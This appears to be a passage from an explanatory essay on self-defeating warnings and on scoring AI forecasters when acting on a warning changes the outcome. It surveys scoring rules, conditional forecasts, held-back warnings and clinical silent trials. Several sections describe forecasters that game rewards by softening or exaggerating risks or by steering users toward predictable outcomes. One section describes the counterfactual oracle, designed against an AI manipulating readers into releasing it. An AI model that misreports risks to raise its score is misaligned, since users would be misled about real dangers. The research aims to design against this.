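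A warner can also help by stating the condition openly, as Levmore's clever teacher does, so that nobody can call the warning a failed prediction if the student studies and passes. In the example with the two kinds of assistant, a statement like that would remind the user to allow for the precaution. Levmore concedes that a plain prediction of doom is more likely to get people to act, so the clearer statement may prevent less harm. It is also harder to prove wrong, which protects bad forecasters as well as good ones. (Scoring such statements fairly is a separate problem.)

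People may still thank the warner if they value the precaution for its own sake. A student who studied keeps the knowledge, and young athletes who train for years without winning a gold medal are rarely angry with the coach who encouraged them. But people seldom value paying a garage fee or evacuating for anything except the protection it provides.

For anyone who plans to train on users' ratings, Levmore's most important point is that people can also treat an unnecessary warning as a success. Companies that sell courses for college entrance exams warn applicants that they'll do badly without one. Applicants who take a course and do well can't tell what they would have scored otherwise, and the industry thrives even though Levmore notes little evidence that the courses help much. Similarly, a leader who warns of a hostile neighbour and builds up the army can look wise when the neighbour arms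 itself in response. A parking assistant could benefit in the same way by warning drivers on mornings when no warden is coming, because many would pay $5, find no ticket and feel grateful.

Whether users give too little credit or too much therefore depends heavily on what they can see afterwards and how burdensome the precaution was. Suppose that 90 of the 100 drivers on the street move their cars, as in the earlier example. When they return, they see tickets on eight of the ten cars that stayed, so they know the warning was right. If all 100 had moved, there would be no tickets, and a driver who had paid for the garage might well feel cheated. Almost everyone acted on the ozone warnings, and so many organisations prepared for the year 2000 that there were hardly any unprepared ones left to show what would have happened.

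An assistant's private warnings will often leave better evidence than that, because other people get no warning or ignore it. The bank balance can be checked too. With chest pain there is nothing to check, so a patient may give the assistant undeserved thanks after a cheap, reassuring appointment, or rate it badly after a week of unpleasant tests even though its advice saved their life.

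## Can a better scoring rule protect honest warnings?

Because users can also misjudge a warning in hindsight, a developer may prefer to keep grading forecasts against outcomes and look for a better scoring rule. Theorists have proposed several, and some remove the reward for misleading the user. It is harder to reward an accurate estimate of what the risk would be if nobody acted, which is the number the user most needs.

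### Rewarding forecasts that stay correct

Under the Brier score, the parking assistant did best by reporting 47.5%, after which 45.8% of drivers got a fine. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether another proper scoring rule could make the best report a fixed point, one that matches the resulting rate. They proved that if people's responses vary smoothly with the report but are otherwise random, the best report under any smooth proper rule is almost never a fixed point.

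With two outcomes, however, a designer can make the gap as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. One version of the rule gives a score of e^(Kr) × (1/K + 1 − r) if the harm happens and e^(Kr) × (1/K − r) if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability and K is a number the designer chooses. When the forecast has no influence, honest reporting earns the highest expected score, as under any proper rule. When it does, the gap between the highest-scoring report and the resulting probability of harm is s/K, where s is again the slope of the response. In the parking example s is −0.72, so setting K to 72 reduces the gap to one percentage point. The assistant reports 45.9%, and 46.9% of drivers get a fine.

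The disadvantage is that the stakes become extremely uneven. With K at 72, the same misreport lowers the forecaster's expected score about 160,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained this way might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars near two thirds and a few cents near one half. They also prove that every rule with this guarantee has uneven stakes, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

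No scoring rule can provide the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose the assistant has to give separate probabilities for no fine, a fine and a tow. Under any scoring rule, some pattern of responses to the forecast makes the highest-scoring report inaccurate. When the forecast has little influence, the unavoidable error grows roughly in proportion to that influence.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated the Brier score with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses. The average error was 0.10, measured as the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and the actual probabilities after the report. In a two-outcome forecast, that equals an error of about 7 percentage points. The best-scoring reports were an average of 0.15 from the fixed point. The simulated responses weren't modelled on real people, so these figures show only that sizeable errors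 can occur without contrived examples.

A developer can also reach a fixed point by changing the training so that the model treats the latest outcomes as given when it chooses its next forecast, as happened when the developer kept refitting the parking assistant to recent fines. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such training leads to fixed points under suitable conditions, and that prediction markets with many small traders come close to fixed points.

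Such methods don't favour one fixed point over another, which matters when there are several. In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers react in such a way that a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. By their formula, a model that keeps adjusting to recent outcomes ends up at 10% if it starts a little below 60%, and at 90% if it starts a little above. A model that maximised its Brier reward would be worse for the bank, because it would announce that a run was certain, which would make one 95% likely. Self-defeating warnings don't raise the problem of several fixed points, because if a higher forecast always means a lower risk, at most one forecast can equal the risk it produces.

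That one forecast, 46.5%, is of little use to the drivers, though. The average driver who hears it loses about $49, compared with $26 for a driver who hears 80%. In this model of how people respond, the fixed point is p/(1 + pk), so it falls as people respond more strongly. Suppose everyone who stays will get a fine, and everyone would move if told so. Then p and k are both 1, and the only forecast that comes true is 50%. A driver who hears 50% can't tell this situation from one in which wardens fine half the street at random, whatever drivers do.

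### One forecast for each action

An adviser can avoid this by stating two probabilities. In the earlier example of the cracked dam, the adviser could tell the owner that the dam has an 80% chance of failing if the water stays high and an 8% chance if the owner lowers it.

The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for disasters in general. It suggests that climate scientists sound more alarming in the popular media than in their papers because they worry that a forecast that accounted for society's response would weaken that response. A conditional forecast would let them describe both the danger and the likely effect of acting on it. The post adds that conditional forecasts would reveal hidden assumptions. For example, two people who give very different chances of an AI disaster may agree about the technology and disagree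 only about how strictly governments will regulate it.

A reader's reply to the post suggests treating many plain forecasts as descriptions of the "default trajectory", meaning what would happen if nobody changed course. People probably understand an 80% warning that way, but a grader who compares it with the actual outcome ignores that condition.

Boeken and colleagues explain why conditioning on the action makes a correct forecast possible. If the forecast affects the outcome only by changing what the owner does, it has no further effect once the action is fixed. A dam with high water is equally likely to fail whether its owner heard an 80% forecast of failure, a 20% forecast or none. In their Covid example, no single forecast could be correct, but a conditional forecast could correctly predict many cases without social distancing and few with it.

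This works only if the listed actions cover every way the forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose a patient hears that the risk of a heart attack is 20% without a certain drug. The patient refuses the drug but is frightened enough to stop smoking, so the risk without the drug is now below 20%. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome by any route outside the listed actions, then for some pattern of responses no conditional forecast is correct. Hudson gives a milder example, in which a professor going to lunch asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can no longer influence the result through the choice of restaurant, but can still influence what the professor orders.

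A more detailed list of actions reduces this problem but can't remove it entirely if, as Harel argued about fixed points, people sometimes respond in ways nobody anticipated.

Each prediction also has to reflect the effect of the action, not just what happened to people who took it. Boeken and colleagues assume that nothing else influences both the choice and the outcome. Without that assumption, predictions can mislead, as when a pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

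Epidemic modellers made conditional forecasts on a large scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. From December 2020, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project its course months ahead under stated assumptions, and collected nearly 1.8 million projections. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until unexpected variants made their assumptions wrong. While the assumptions held, a combination of the teams' projections was consistently more reliable than any single model.

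So useful conditional forecasts are possible even for something as hard to predict as an epidemic. But the evaluation could test them only when reality resembled one of the scenarios. Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues (2021) point out in *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* that scenarios typically never come about, so nobody can check them directly against later data. The dam owner who lowers the water can't check the 80% directly for the same reason.

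### Why ordinary scores still mislead

Suppose the parking assistant now forecasts the risk of a fine if the driver doesn't move the car, and the grader scores that forecast only when the car isn't moved. An averted fine then no longer counts as an error. In the cases that are scored, an honest forecast of 80% has an average Brier score of 0.16.

If the reward is minus the Brier score, the assistant receives −0.16 on average when a driver ignores the forecast and 0 when the driver heeds it. It does better if drivers move, so it has an incentive to exaggerate the risk. If the reward is instead one minus the Brier score, the assistant receives 0.84 on average when the driver ignores the forecast and still 0 when the driver heeds it. This gives it an incentive to play down the risk so that drivers stay.

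Developers already use both versions. Turtel and colleagues rewarded one of their models with minus the Brier score, and Afifi and colleagues used one minus the Brier score. Adding one to the reward doesn't change the incentive for a forecast that the grader always scores, but here it reverses the incentive. If the drivers respond as before, so that a report of r persuades a fraction 0.9 × r of them to move, the best report under one version is very far from the best report under the other.

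| Reward when the driver stays | Best report | Drivers who get a fine |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the Brier score | 100% | 8% |
| One minus the Brier score | 36% | 54% |

An honest report of 80% would leave 22% of drivers with a fine, so the exaggeration helps drivers here. It wouldn't help if the garage cost $60 and the true risk were 50%. The best report under the first reward would still be 100%, and nine in ten drivers would pay $60 to avoid an average loss of $50.

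The grader could remove the problem by giving the assistant a score of −0.16 for every driver who moved. The assistant would then gain nothing by changing how many drivers moved, and reporting 80% would be best. But to choose −0.16, the grader would already need to know that the risk was 80%.

A more natural rule asks for both forecasts and scores whichever one matches the action the user took. Boeken and colleagues show that this fails too, because a forecaster can steer people towards the action whose result is easier to predict. An honest forecast of probability x has an average Brier score of x × (1 − x), which is highest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end. For the dam, the average is 0.16 if the water stays high and about 0.07 if the owner lowers it. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster has a reason to want the water lowered, which in this case is also the right decision.

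Scoring only the forecast for the option that is chosen can reward a forecaster for discouraging a useful precaution. Suppose a patient has a 98% chance of dying without an operation and a 40% chance with it. If the forecaster reports both numbers honestly, the patient has the operation, and the average Brier score is 0.24. If the forecaster says instead that 99% of patients die after the operation, the patient refuses it, and the 98% forecast gets an average score of 0.02, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Nobody finds out that the 99% was false, because the patient never had the operation. In general, this way of scoring favours a precaution only when the risk that remains after it is further from 50% than the risk without it.

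In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fix this if it treats every outcome alike, regardless of which ones the user prefers. As Hudson describes their result, with a single forecaster and a user who always takes the action that looks best on the forecasts, no such rule can ensure both that the user takes the best action and that the forecaster is honest about it.

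Boeken and colleagues prove a broader version that doesn't assume users respond sensibly. For any ordinary scoring rule, there is some pattern of responses under which misreporting earns a better expected score, even about the action the user then takes. Their proof relies on users who choose a hard-to-predict action when the forecast is correct and an easy one when it is wrong in a particular way. Few people behave like that, so the result rules out a universal guarantee but is weak evidence of trouble in any given case. The operation example is more worrying because the patient behaves reasonably.

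### Giving the forecaster a stake

Othman and Sandholm's result does not rule out scoring rules that take into account what the user wants. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a firm that asks an expert which action to take and what will happen if it follows the advice. They show that every rule that never gives the expert a reason to recommend the wrong action amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the firm's project.

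Suppose a dam failure would cost the owner $100 million and lowering the water costs $5 million. The owner loses $80 million on average if the water stays high and $13 million if it is lowered, including the cost of lowering it. An engineer whose fee includes 0.01% of the owner's gains and losses earns $6,700 more on average if the owner lowers the water, and gains nothing by steering the owner towards a failure that is easier to predict.

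The owner can learn a little more by offering extra shares at rising prices. The engineer buys until the next share costs more than it is worth, which reveals the project's expected value in their view. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that this expected value is the only information about the outcome that the expert can have a positive reason to report honestly under such a rule. An additional payment for accurately estimating the probability of a particular harm would again tempt the expert to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. With several experts, the owner must also prevent any of them from betting against the project, since an expert who profits from its failure has a reason to give bad advice.

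These rules give the engineer every reason to recommend lowering the water, but no particular reason to say that the risk is 80% if the owner doesn't, since the fee depends only on what happens after the owner follows the advice. That may not matter if the owner simply does what the engineer recommends, but it does if the owner wants to weigh the risk against something the engineer doesn't know about, such as a promise to supply a nearby town with water.

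The owner also has to say in advance how bad each outcome would be. Hudson objects that people often find this difficult, and that an outcome might change what they want or their ability to report it honestly. (Any reward based on users' results has to face that objection.)

Boeken and colleagues found a way to restore some reward for accuracy. If the right decision is worth at least a known amount more to the forecaster than any other, a smaller accuracy bonus can't make the wrong decision attractive. The engineer's stake is worth $6,700 more with the water lowered, so the owner can safely offer an accuracy bonus of up to $6,000. This doesn't contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof, which covers every possible case, including those where two actions are almost equally good.

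The method assumes that somebody knows the size of the margin before hearing the advice. Boeken and colleagues suggest this might be reasonable for drastic choices, such as a risky operation or a bold marketing campaign. For close decisions, the bonus has to be tiny. The bonus also rewards only the forecast about the action taken, in this case the 8%.

### Taking out the reward for predictability

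Boeken and colleagues also propose a scoring rule that doesn't require anyone to put a value on outcomes. If a forecaster reports r and the true probability is x, the average Brier score is (r − x)² + x(1 − x). The first term measures how wrong the forecast was, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome was. The second term is what gives the forecaster a reason to steer patients away from the operation. They suggest scoring only the first term, which they estimate from a group of people who heard the same forecast.

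Suppose 100 drivers hear that 80% of those who stay will get a fine. Then 72 move and 28 stay, and 22 of those 28 get a fine. The grader squares the difference between the forecast of 80% and the observed 79%, then subtracts a small correction, because the rate among only 28 drivers will rarely match even a perfect forecast exactly. The grader does the same for the drivers who moved and averages the two results, weighted by the size of each group. An honest forecaster has an average penalty of zero, however many drivers heed the warning.

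This repair preserves useful warnings better than the others, because it rewards the forecaster for getting the 80% right and never counts an averted fine as a mistake. However, it penalizes understatements more than equally large exaggerations. If drivers respond as before, the average penalty is 0.018 for telling them 60% but only 0.004 for telling them 100%, because few drivers stay to show that 100% was too high. A model that learned from noisy scores would probably correct its understatements faster than its exaggerations.

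The method has to be applied to conditional forecasts. If the assistant gave one number for all drivers and the grader compared it with the share of them who got a fine, the penalty would be zero at the fixed point of 46.5%.

It also needs at least two people in each group. A street full of parked cars can meet that condition, but one patient with chest pain or one cracked dam can't, and if every driver moves there is nobody left to test the 80%. The people in each group must face the same underlying risk as well. If some regulars know the warden's habits and stay only when they are safe, fewer than 80% of the drivers who stay will get a fine, and the honest forecast will look too high. (Another approach gives more weight to the less common action, but the grader then has to know how likely each person was to choose it, which is easiest if someone decides by lot.)

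### Making forecasters compete

Hudson keeps ordinary scoring rules but uses at least two forecasters. Each forecaster's reward is its accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals, so the rewards add up to zero. If a forecaster steers the user towards a more predictable outcome, its rivals' scores improve as much as its own, so it gains nothing.

In the operation example, suppose one forecaster honestly says that 40% of patients die with the operation and 98% without it. The other tries the earlier trick and says that 99% die with it. In Hudson's simplest version, the patient believes the more favourable forecast for each action, so the patient has the operation anyway. The dishonest forecaster's average Brier score is then 0.59, which is 0.35 worse than the honest forecaster's 0.24. If both had lied, either could have gained the same advantage by telling the truth.

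False reassurance scores even worse. A forecaster who says that only 10% of patients die without the operation will persuade the patient to refuse it, and will then be wrong about what happens. The forecaster's penalty will exceed an honest rival's by (0.98 − 0.10)², or about 0.77. This is the scheme's most attractive feature for warnings, because someone who acts on a false reassurance also tests it.

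Hudson proves that when the forecasters all know the true probabilities, and none can gain by changing its report alone, the user takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about that action. The user's values don't have to be specified for the proof, because the user makes the choice. Hudson also proves that, among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers are unlikely to create such an incentive by accident.

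The scheme can also work for long lists of actions. The user splits the list in half, asks the forecasters about each half, keeps the better one and repeats, so a thousand actions need about ten comparisons. The professor could narrow the choice to a single dish this way.

The forecast for the action not taken has much weaker protection. Suppose the risk of staying is 80%, but both forecasters tell the parked drivers it is 10%. The drivers still move, because the $5 garage is worth paying for at any risk above 5%, and neither forecaster loses anything. Neither would gain by exposing the other. An honest report of 80% would only give drivers another reason to move, and a forecaster who said 4% to make them stay would be further from the truth than its rival. So the drivers do the right thing but may hear almost any number above 5%. However, a driver whose garage charges $20 would hear 10%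 and stay when moving was the better choice.

The assumption that all the forecasters know the same things is also a serious limitation for warnings. Suppose one engineer has seen the crack and says the dam has an 80% chance of failing if the water stays high, while a second has missed it and says 1%. An owner who believes the more favourable forecast leaves the water where it is. The second engineer will probably get a very bad score, but only after the dam has failed.

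Hudson proposes an alternative in which the user averages the forecasts of two forecasters. The owner would then see a risk of about 40% and lower the water. This proof also assumes that the forecasters share the same knowledge, so it doesn't show that averaging will lead to good decisions when one knows more than the other. Hudson thinks the assumption is less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model, but then both may miss the crack.

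Hudson's simulation gives some support to using one model. Hudson also trained some networks that had already learned to steer the decision-maker. Making a network compete with a slightly altered copy of itself reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. But the simulated decision-maker chose partly at random, favoring better actions, so every forecast had some chance of being tested. That isn't the case when drivers always move if the risk is above 5%.

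### Asking only about the near future

Epidemic forecasters can keep their scores fair more simply, by grading forecasts over periods too short for anyone to change the result much. Between October and December 2020, 13 teams in the study by Bracher and colleagues forecast weekly Covid-19 cases and deaths in Germany and Poland up to four weeks ahead. The evaluation concentrated on the first two weeks, when new restrictions would have less effect.

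On 19 October, several models correctly predicted that cases in Germany would rise, but then the curve flattened, presumably because of a partial lockdown and a change in testing. Grading the later weeks would have penalized those models partly because the lockdown had slowed the epidemic. Even two-week forecasts aren't completely safe from this problem. The average error of one combined forecast of weekly German cases grew from about 11,500 at one week to 37,600 at two, although forecasts get harder with distance even when nobody intervenes.

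A short-term forecast can still be valuable. A hospital that knows how many patients to expect next week can find beds and staff without changing the number who fall ill. This works because the hospital is preparing for the illness rather than trying to prevent it. A warning meant to prevent harm is usually not much use if it comes too late to affect the outcome. A driver who hears about a parking fine while the warden is writing it gets an accurate forecast but can no longer avoid the fine.

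A developer could instead train an assistant on short-term questions and hope that its skill carries over to longer-term warnings. Nobody would grade those warnings, so the reward itself would never favour softening them. It also wouldn't correct an assistant that was accurate about next week but far too alarmed, or far too calm, about next year.

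## Can holding back some warnings show which ones were right?

If every warned driver on a street moves the car, the grader can check an 80% forecast only by looking at drivers who should have been warned but weren't. The assistant can create such cases by holding back some warnings, which it records but shows to nobody.

Each Tuesday, the assistant records its estimate of the risk of a fine for every parked car. A random draw then picks 5% of the cars, whose drivers get no message, while the other drivers get theirs as usual. The grader later checks which unwarned drivers were fined and uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecasts for all the cars in the 5%. Forecasts that drivers saw earn nothing, whether or not those drivers were fined.

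A forecast that nobody reads can't change the outcome, so the theorems about proper scoring rules apply again. At a true risk of 80%, an honest report has an average Brier score of 0.16. The softened report of 47.5%, which scored best when drivers read every message, now has a worse score of 0.27. The assistant doesn't know which forecasts the draw will hide, so it does best to report 80% every time, including in the messages that reach drivers.

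Holding back warnings also removes the advantage of vague wording. If the risk is 95% and nobody reads the warning, a vague parking warning and a specific one are both right 95% of the time. But a message that names the nearest garage scores no better than one that leaves it out, so the developer has to encourage helpful wording in some other way.

The draw has to include reassuring forecasts as well as alarming ones. Otherwise, an assistant rewarded with minus the Brier score could avoid every penalty by never giving an alarming forecast. A forecast's content also mustn't affect its chance of being hidden. If a developer exempts every warning above 90% and the reward is one minus the Brier score, an assistant that estimates a 95% risk gets a reward only if it reports 90% or less, so it would learn to understate its most serious warnings. It is safer to exempt whole subjects, such as chest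 pain, before the assistant gives a number.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this method for an AI that only answers questions but might be clever enough to manipulate its readers, perhaps into releasing it from confinement. In their "counterfactual oracle", a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. It can't increase its reward by influencing a reader, and its best answer is what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

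*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same argument with a diagram of causes and effects. The answer still affects the real world, but the reward no longer depends on what happens there, so the incentive to influence events disappears.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the prediction was hidden, each company earned a fixed amount between 0 and 25. If it was public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the network's prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. For example, if a company would earn 6 when the prediction is hidden, the trained network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction makes the company earn 7.8. A forecaster who wanted to be right in public would have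 predicted 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5.

These predictions were self-fulfilling, but the same thing would happen with warnings. An honest assistant would still look wrong to anyone who compared its visible warnings with what happened, and its developer would have to accept that. If a company chose its next model by the visible record, it would bring back the pressure it had removed from training.

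The oracle can answer only questions whose outcome someone can check after its answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. Erasure tests a forecast of what happens when nobody responds to the warning, but testing a forecast of what happens after some other action requires someone to take that action.

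### Giving every action a chance

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) deals with the general problem. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company invests in whichever looks more likely to make a profit and pays the expert for improving the forecast for that option.

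If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, where the expert had nothing to add, and the fee is zero. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and pays the expert 2/9 on average (about 0.22).

Chen and colleagues solve this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the fee by that chance. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. Suppose the company takes the better-looking option 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the expert is honest, the company tries solar only one time in ten, but the fee is ten times as large when it does, so correcting the solar forecast is still worth 0.22 on average. The lie about wind now lowers the expert's fee by an average of 0.32, whichever option it makes more likely, so the dishonest expert loses about 0.10 overall.

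Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If the assistant might mark any question, and the ones less likely to be marked count for more, a student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything. Students then have no reason to neglect a question. But nobody would study for a question that the assistant could never mark, just as experts have no reason to be accurate about an action that nobody will take.

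The disadvantage is that the company must sometimes make the investment that looks worse. That may be tolerable for solar panels, but the owner of a cracked dam can't leave the water high one time in twenty just to give an engineer a reason to report honestly.

Holding back warnings is milder, because it randomizes only who gets the message, and people still choose what to do. A driver who gets no warning can still move the car. If every forecast has the same 5% chance of being hidden and scored, counting each scored case 20 times doesn't change which report is best. The weights matter when the chances differ. If a developer hides 10% of parking warnings but only 1% of rent warnings, counting each hidden parking warning 10 times and each hidden rent warning 100 times keeps parking cases from being overrepresented in training.

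### What the information costs

Suppose the assistant would normally warn 1,000 drivers who each have an 80% risk of a fine, and a warning removes 90% of that risk. If all of them are warned, 80 get a fine. If the assistant withholds 5% of the warnings, 40 of the 50 unwarned drivers get a fine instead of 4, which adds 36 fines. With the $5 garage, those 50 drivers lose about $3,400 more in total than if they had been warned.

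Hiding fewer warnings does less harm but gives a less reliable measurement.

| Share hidden | Drivers not warned | Extra fines | Times each scored case counts | Typical error in the measured risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | 13 percentage points |
| 5% | 50 | 36 | 20 | 6 percentage points |
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 5 | 3 percentage points |

Halving the error takes four times as many unwarned drivers. The error depends on the number of unwarned drivers, not their share of all users. A service with a million users can therefore withhold warnings from a much smaller share of them than a small service can, but it must leave just as many drivers unwarned to get the same error.

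A grader can detect large distortions with fairly few hidden cases. Telling an honest forecast of 80% from a softened one of 60% with reasonable confidence takes about 64 hidden cases, which cause about 46 extra fines. Telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,000 cases and causes more than 700 extra fines. Holding back warnings could therefore stop an assistant from halving its stated risks, but using this method to correct the last few percentage points would cause many more fines.

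Small chances also make the rewards erratic. In Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), *Securities Based Decision Markets*, forecasters trade contracts instead of submitting probabilities, and a winning contract on an action that had a 5% chance pays $20 instead of $1. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn that such payments vary widely and can cause large losses for whoever pays them. They suggest asking forecasters to predict related evidence that the decision can't affect. A parking assistant could predict whether a warden will visit the street, which the grader can check even if every car has gone. This works only where such evidence exists, and there is none for chest pain.

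Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, calculated how many patients should go without a risk score so that a hospital can safely retrain its model. Their example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. Leaving more women without a score makes the next model more accurate for everyone, but those women miss the benefit of the current one. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they put the best number to leave without a score at about 10,000 with one method and 13,000 with another, though they had to use synthetic data to estimate how quickly the model would improve.

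Withholding the score could harm few women in this example. About 250 of 10,000 women would develop pre-eclampsia without aspirin, and aspirin prevents a little over a third of cases. Even if the score would have identified every woman who would develop the condition, fewer than 1 in 100 of the women without a score could be harmed by not having one, compared with 72 in 100 of the unwarned drivers.

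Each withheld warning causes p × h extra harms on average, and a warning's measured accuracy drops by the same amount when people act on it. Withholding warnings therefore causes little extra harm mainly where heeded warnings barely distort the score, and much more where the distortion is serious.

### Gentler ways to learn the same thing

A developer can collect outcomes before anyone relies on the system. *AI as an intervention* describes "silent trials", in which a medical model runs in the background without influencing care. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports an example from Britain's National Health Service, where radiologists and other clinicians could not see the AI's output, which researchers reviewed afterwards. This was meant to protect patients from the mistakes of an untested system. For a system that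 predicts preventable harms, a silent run also keeps people's reactions to its warnings from affecting its accuracy score.

An assistant could start with a silent run, forecasting rent payments privately for three months before sending its first message. This would delay the launch but wouldn't take away any warnings users already had. But the results go out of date as users and banks change their habits, and a silent run can't show how people will respond to a warning. It also proves little about a model that can detect that nobody is receiving its forecasts. Hospitals, which also use silent trials, have no agreed method for them. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that these trials varied widely in their terms and reporting and that no formal guidance existed.

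A service can also launch in stages, in random order. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, mention such a trial in Wales, which gave family doctors a model for predicting emergency hospital admissions. Practices still waiting for the model show what happens without its scores, and every practice eventually gets them. The comparison ends once the last practice has joined, so it can't be used to keep correcting a model for years.

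The most informative of these methods is a randomised trial, which in effect holds back half of the warnings. *Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a model that predicts blood clots in patients at a children's hospital in Nashville, Tennessee. The model calculated patients' risk every day, over 17,427 hospital stays. In a randomly chosen half of the stays, nobody acted on the result. In the other half, a blood specialist reviewed patients with a risk of 2.5% or more and, where it seemed safe, advised their doctors to give a drug that prevents clots.

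The control group had 58 clots and the group with the warnings had 77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Walker and colleagues measured the model's accuracy only in the control group, because the advice might have changed outcomes in the other. In the control group, the model had flagged 86% of the patients who developed clots and 10% of those who didn't. Of the 932 flagged patients in that group, 50 developed clots, so a flagged patient's risk without a warning was about 5.4%.

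In the other group, 71 of 974 flagged patients developed clots, or 7.3%. The warnings came true slightly more often where staff heard them, the opposite of what self-defeating warnings would produce. That isn't surprising, because few of the warnings led to treatment. The specialists didn't review patients at weekends or on holidays, and they judged many others unsuitable for the drug. They recommended it for 287 patients, and doctors gave it to 74, fewer than 8% of the flagged patients. F. Perry Wilson, a doctor writing for The Hospitalist, looked at the 77 patients who developed clots. The model had flagged 71 of them, specialists had recommended treatment for 16, and 7 had received it.

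So the trial shows how to measure a model's accuracy without interference from its own warnings, although the warnings hardly interfered in this case. A trial in which doctors followed most of the advice would be a much better test of how far acting on warnings lowers measured accuracy.

### Learning from ignored warnings

People ignore many warnings anyway, and a grader could check those without hiding any. The blood-clot trial shows why this can mislead.

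| Flagged patients | Number | Developed a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 932 | 5.4% |
| Doctors didn't follow the advice | 213 | 4.2% |
| Doctors followed the advice | 74 | 9.5% |

Doctors probably tended to accept the advice for the patients in most danger, which would explain why the table shows clots more than twice as common with a drug meant to prevent them. The model had also given higher risks to patients in the last row, and after Walker and colleagues allowed for this, the groups didn't clearly differ. That row contains only seven clots, so chance may have played a part too.

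Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, explain when untreated patients can still help check a model, even though it rated most of them as low-risk. In the earlier hospital, the model flagged 1,000 patients at 40% risk and rated 9,000 others at 2%. If staff treat nine in ten of the flagged patients, chosen at random, the untreated patients have 220 events, of which the model flagged only 40. The model's sensitivity then appears to be 18%, when it would be 69% if staff treated nobody. But among the 100 untreated patients rated at 40% risk, 40 still have the event. Feng and colleagues therefore compare outcomes only among patients with the same predicted risk.

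Even then, one of two conditions has to hold. The first, conditional exchangeability, requires that among patients with the same predicted risk, the choice of whom to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This would hold if the choice depended only on which nurse was on duty. The comparison can adjust for other factors doctors consider if they are in the records, such as age, but the condition fails if doctors act on something unrecorded, such as how ill the patient looks.

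The second condition allows for such hidden reasons but requires their effect to stay the same over time. Suppose patients with a stated risk of 40% do have that risk, but doctors treat the ones who look worst, so only 30% of the untreated patients have the event. If the rate among untreated patients later falls to 20% and the ten-point gap hasn't changed, the risk for the whole group must have fallen from 40% to 30%. The hospital can detect this change without knowing how large the gap is.

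This is enough to alert a hospital when its model has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues used the method on a calculator for nausea after surgery, and it raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic. But it isn't enough for training, because a reward based on the untreated patients would train the model to predict 30%. The gap is also unlikely to stay the same if doctors gradually come to trust the model and treat more of the patients it flags.

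Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues say that untreated patients who had a score can't replace patients who never had one. Scoring an AI adviser only on ignored warnings also gives it a reason to influence who ignores them, as the parking example showed. The random draw avoids this because what the adviser says can't change who goes unwarned.

A hospital could also randomise the treatment itself where the stakes are low. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. They compare data collected when doctors choose who gets a follow-up appointment with data collected when appointments are assigned at random. If doctors mostly follow up the high-risk patients, the model's warnings look less reliable than they are, and its predictions that a patient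 won't soon return look more reliable. Assigning appointments at random removes both errors.

### Who can go unwarned?

Withholding a warning may be indefensible even if everyone would benefit from the result. Chislett and colleagues generally favour leaving some patients without scores, but they contrast two cases. In Scotland, a model estimates each patient's risk of an emergency admission over the next year, and family doctors can look up the score. Withholding it is unlikely to do immediate harm because the score is only a small part of what the doctor considers. The Epic sepsis model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for a condition that can kill quickly. Chislett and colleagues call withholding those alerts "a gross violation" of research ethics, even with consent.

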